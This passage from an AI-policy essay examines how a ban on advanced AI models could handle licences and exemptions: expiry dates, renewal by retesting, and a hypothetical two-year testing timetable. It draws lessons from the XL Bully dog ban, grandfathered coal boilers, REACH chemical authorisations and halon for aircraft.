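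The events of June support this charge. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were big American companies and agencies. The European Union had gained access after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model.

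Rasser replies that a licensing agency could hardly be more open to capture than the present system. In June, Amazon's chief executive took the company's findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the government acted without publishing any evidence. Rasser's agency would have leaders with fixed, staggered terms, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. It would have to publish unclassified findings, and courts could review its orders. It would also need far more money than the government now spends. CAISI, which Rasser wants to build on, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024.

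This is a good argument for licensing through a proper agency rather than by private phone call, but it is less convincing as a defence of licensing itself, because people can download GLM-5.3 today without anybody's permission. Taking the model from them and leaving it with the largest companies would concentrate power even if every official were honest.

Licence terms could prevent much of this. If no holder could sell products based on a banned model, a large company would gain little commercially from having one. Publicly funded hosts could serve small clinics and universities on the same terms as large ones, and officials could publish the name of every holder. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include the protections American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are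 speech. These protections usually include clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

Governments are the harder problem, since they would write the rules and could license their own armies and intelligence services. Miotti's treaty would forbid this by applying its ban to armed forces as well as civilians. If a treaty allowed military licences, each government would have to trust its rivals to use the licensed models only for defence. The Soviet smallpox programme is a reason to doubt that they would.

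## Should permission to keep a model expire?

A place on a registry, or a licence to keep a banned model, could last indefinitely or expire under a sunset clause, which ends a rule or permission on a set date. An AI ban could contain three kinds of sunset clause, which are easy to confuse.

If the exemption had an end date, such as 1 January 2033, people would have to give up the exempt models then. This makes sense if old models become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them, or if people will need them less once replacements exist. Europe's AI Act has a milder rule, which requires developers of older models to meet its duties from August 2027. A threshold that falls every January works much like a series of end dates, with the strongest models losing their exemption first.

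With a renewal date, officials would have to test each grandfathered model again, and any model that passed would stay legal. Legislators could adopt this rule without predicting whether the danger will rise or fall, though they would have to trust the test.

If the ban itself had an end date, it would expire unless the legislature renewed it. An end date makes sense if the danger falls with time, perhaps because researchers learn to control advanced AI, or if politicians should have to defend such a drastic law again. Congress set the 1994 assault weapons ban to expire after ten years and let it lapse in 2004.

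A law could combine these clauses, but the dates would have to fit together. If the exemption ended in 2032 and the ban in 2033, holders would have to delete a model a year before they could legally download a better one, and many would probably keep theirs until then.

### Dogs that can't breed

Exemptions for physical goods often need no end date because the goods wear out or die. Britain relied on this when it banned the XL Bully, a large, powerful type of dog, in England and Wales. Owners who applied in time could keep their dogs. The government's guidance, *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, says they must have the dog neutered, keep it muzzled and on a lead in public, and not breed from it, sell it or give it away. Applications have closed, and only a court can now exempt another dog.

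Defra's *XL Bully dogs* (2026), the environment department's reply to a freedom of information request, counts 55,837 exempt dogs in January 2026, excluding those that had died or gone abroad. The government originally estimated there were about 10,000, according to the Animal Sentience Committee, which advises it on animal welfare. Even the youngest exempt dogs are now nearly three years old, so almost all will probably be dead by 2040 without any official having to order it.

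A ban on derivative models would be a much weaker restriction than neutering is for dogs. It would stop people from legally making new versions of a model, but not from sharing exact copies. To match the rules on dogs, a law would have to ban sharing copies too, and even then the existing copies would never age. Neutering is also permanent, whereas anyone with the original weights would still be able to fine-tune them. A derivative ban could slow improvement by making it illegal to publish fine-tuned models, but it wouldn't affect scaffolding.

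Britain also had to change the conditions of its exemption for banned dogs. Owners needed liability insurance, but the only provider withdrew. Defra's *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026) announced that the requirement would end in July, and that from November owners could not leave young children alone with the dogs. Insurance for a banned AI model could also become unavailable, so if a licence required it, officials would need the power to replace a condition that nobody can meet.

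### Power plants that stayed open

The US Congress also expected an exemption to fade by itself. In 1977 it created New Source Review, a programme under the Clean Air Act that in effect required scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, on new coal boilers. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. Lawmakers thought boilers lasted about 30 years, but *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 40% of those running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

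The exemption was part of the reason. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, so an old boiler without one had a large advantage over a new one. The published version of the study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, half of the boilers would retire within about 17 years without the exemption and 43 with it.

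Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or nearly seven weeks. The study puts the harm from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion, so the cost is very uncertain, but both versions found that exempt boilers ran more and retired later.

This fits a more general argument by Stavins, in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, that stricter rules for new equipment delay the replacement of old equipment and can even increase pollution. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that some exemptions are desirable, but argue that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness to existing owners doesn't justify them.

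Flatt and Connolly, in *‘Grandfathered’ Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control*, describe companies that also used the allowance for minor repairs to make life-extending upgrades without the pollution controls those upgrades required. Someone with an exempt model would have a similar reason to describe a major improvement as light fine-tuning.

Ending the exemption proved difficult. In 1998, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to bring the old plants under the rules within ten years, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced another to end their special treatment. Congress passed neither, as *Billboards and Big Utilities* records. Because the 1977 law set no end date for the exemption, the plants' owners only had to block new legislation, which is usually easier than getting it passed.

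An AI ban would probably make people even more attached to exempt models than power companies were to exempt boilers. A power company could build a new boiler if it paid for a scrubber, but nobody could legally develop a stronger general-purpose model.

### Chemicals with a sunset date

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, lets officials list a dangerous substance and set a sunset date for it. After that date, a company needs an authorisation for each use. To get one, it must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Authorisations come up for review, so the company may have to make its case again some years later.

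The European Chemicals Agency's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) reports 213 applications by December 2020, covering 340 uses. Companies apply when the sunset date of a widely used substance approaches, so the number varied from 77 in 2016 to only six in 2018. On average, the agency's scientific committees recommended review periods 2.7 years shorter than applicants had proposed. When the first 24 authorisations came up for review, the amount of chemicals that companies wanted to use had fallen by 97%, from 19,000 tonnes a year to about 600.

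The results for all 59 listed substances are less dramatic. ECHA's *Changes of market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022) found that companies had made no applications for 25 of them. That may not be a sign of success, because companies had registered only five of the 25 in 2010 and Europe may hardly have used the others. Sales of the remaining 34 fell by about 4% a year from 2010, and by 14% a year after their sunset dates.

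ECHA couldn't show that the law caused these declines, because it didn't compare the listed substances with similar unlisted ones. An earlier ECHA study of Swedish firms did make that comparison. Five years after listing, the firms had cut their use of listed substances by about 40% relative to the unlisted ones, so the deadlines probably helped.

The system worked much worse for chromium(VI) compounds, which manufacturers use to coat metal and plastic. These compounds account for 55% of the 585 uses that companies had applied for by June 2025, according to Doyle's *Authorisation and Restrictions* (2025). The number of applications far exceeded official predictions, and the European Commission fell behind. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft a decision, although the law allows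 three.

Companies that apply on time may keep using a chemical while they wait for a decision. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some were sending in incomplete applications to gain time. The Commission blamed the delays on the number of applications, new court rulings and disagreements among member states.

In early 2026 the Commission extended many chromium authorisations to 1 July 2030, according to CDX's *European Commission Updates REACH Authorisation Decisions List* (2026). That is nearly 13 years after the sunset date for chromium trioxide, the most common of these compounds. ECHA has proposed replacing individual authorisations with a ban that allows six types of use if companies keep exposure and emissions below set limits.

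Some deadlines did hold. The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) shows that the authorisation for the flame retardant HBCDD expired. EU courts annulled an authorisation for two lead chromate pigments, and in 2022 the Commission refused a new one. ECHA reports that companies stopped selling all three substances in the EU.

### Halon for aircraft

Halons are firefighting gases that damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it, developed countries stopped producing and importing new halon 1301 in 1994, and production ended worldwide in 2010, according to the consultancy Jensen Hughes. Owners could still use and recycle existing halon 1301.

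Governments could ask for permission to produce more halon for essential uses. According to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993), expert advisers reviewed the first requests and concluded that some of the uses did not require halon and that existing stocks were adequate. The treaty's members also agreed that countries importing recycled halon should try to keep it for essential uses (UNEP, *International recycled halon bank management*).

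Aircraft still depend on existing halon stocks. UNEP found no acceptable alternative to halon 1301 for engines and cargo holds, and *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world’s existing halon resources*, an industry paper, cites an estimate that commercial aviation will need halons for another 40 to 50 years. A deadline alone could not produce a substitute. Halon stocks shrink as cylinders leak and firefighting uses up the gas, so owners have a reason to save it for important work. Running a model does not use it up, so a law that allowed only essential uses would have to enforce that limit entirely through inspections and penalties.

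### What would replace an expired model?

Many users of a general-purpose model need it for only a few tasks. The accountancy firm could switch to one system that reads tax forms and another that drafts letters. The government could permit such narrow systems, perhaps with dangerous material filtered out of their training data, if they passed the same tests as other models.

Developers would have little reason to build narrow systems while a stronger general model remained free and legal. If the government announced an end date several years ahead, they could count on having customers. If suitable replacements still didn't exist by then, the government could extend permission only for the affected uses.

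Some users, such as safety researchers and security teams, would need more than narrow systems. Like airlines that need halon, they would be better off with a licence for their particular work than with repeated extensions for the general public.

### The last months of a permission

Lobbying would probably peak shortly before an end date, when users could point to jobs and services that depended on the model. A minister who refused an extension would be blamed for the disruption and might be unable to show that the refusal had prevented any harm. The law could make extensions harder to get by requiring applicants to show what alternatives they had tried. It could also cap the total length of extensions, though a later legislature could lift the cap.

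Holders also have less reason to obey the conditions as their permission nears expiry. If a company will lose its model in March whatever it does, the threat of withdrawing permission in February does little to deter it from running forbidden experiments or making hidden copies for later. Fines that don't depend on the permission would help, as would letting companies with good records apply for licences to keep using the model. The problem is smaller when permission can be renewed by retesting, because a company that expects its model to pass still has something to lose.

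### Can retesting catch new methods?

A good retest would use the best fine-tuning and scaffolding available at the time, so it could catch improvements that the original test missed. But it would miss methods that people had kept secret, and any that appeared the week after. The s1 experiment came out about four months after Alibaba released the model it improved. If officials had permitted that model for two years from its release, they would not have had to retest it until about 20 months after s1 came out.

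Officials should be able to bring a test forward when somebody publishes a method that greatly improves several models. They could try the method on a few models first, then retest those closest to the threshold. This would shorten the delay for public methods but not for secret ones.

Retesting every strong original model would be expensive but feasible. If 60 models each needed a worst-case study using $1 million of computing, one round would cost $60 million, or about twice what CAISI has received since 2024. Officials would not have to repeat the study for each holder, which is a large advantage over REACH, where thousands of companies may use the same chemical in different ways.

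### A two-year timetable

Suppose a ban begins in January 2028 and officials consider a capability score of 160 dangerous. They test each model with the best available fine-tuning and scaffolding, then grant permission for two years. If the gains from new methods double every year, a model's score rises by about six points over those two years, so officials set the pass mark at 154. The table tracks three imaginary models.

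| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 152, pass | 146, pass | 140, pass |
| January 2030 | 158, fail | 152, pass | 146, pass |
| January 2032 | already withdrawn | 158, fail | 152, pass |
| January 2034 | already withdrawn | already withdrawn | 158, fail |

The test would become stricter each time, even with the same pass mark, because testers would add the newest methods and give the model as much computing power as the same budget could buy. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, a budget that buys 100 million tokens in 2028 would buy 225 million in 2030 and about 500 million in 2032. Lowering the pass mark as well would count some of the same progress twice.

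With five-year permissions, officials would need a margin of about 14 points and a pass mark of 146, so Model A would be illegal from the start. Two-year renewals would let people keep Model A until 2030. If progress stopped, renewals could keep all three models legal for as long as the ban lasted, whereas a fixed end date would still make them illegal.

The timetable would fail if methods improved much faster than expected. If the gains quadrupled every year, Model A would reach 160 after about 17 months but would stay legal for another seven months, unless officials retested it early.

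Testing could start nine months before each renewal date, with results due three months before it. Hosting sites would stop offering a failed model as soon as the results came out, and businesses would have until the renewal date to switch. If officials missed that date, hosting could stop while existing users kept the model for at most six more months. Users would then have a reason to press for a decision, unlike REACH applicants, who can benefit from delay. But a slow or underfunded agency could still ban harmless models by failing to test them.
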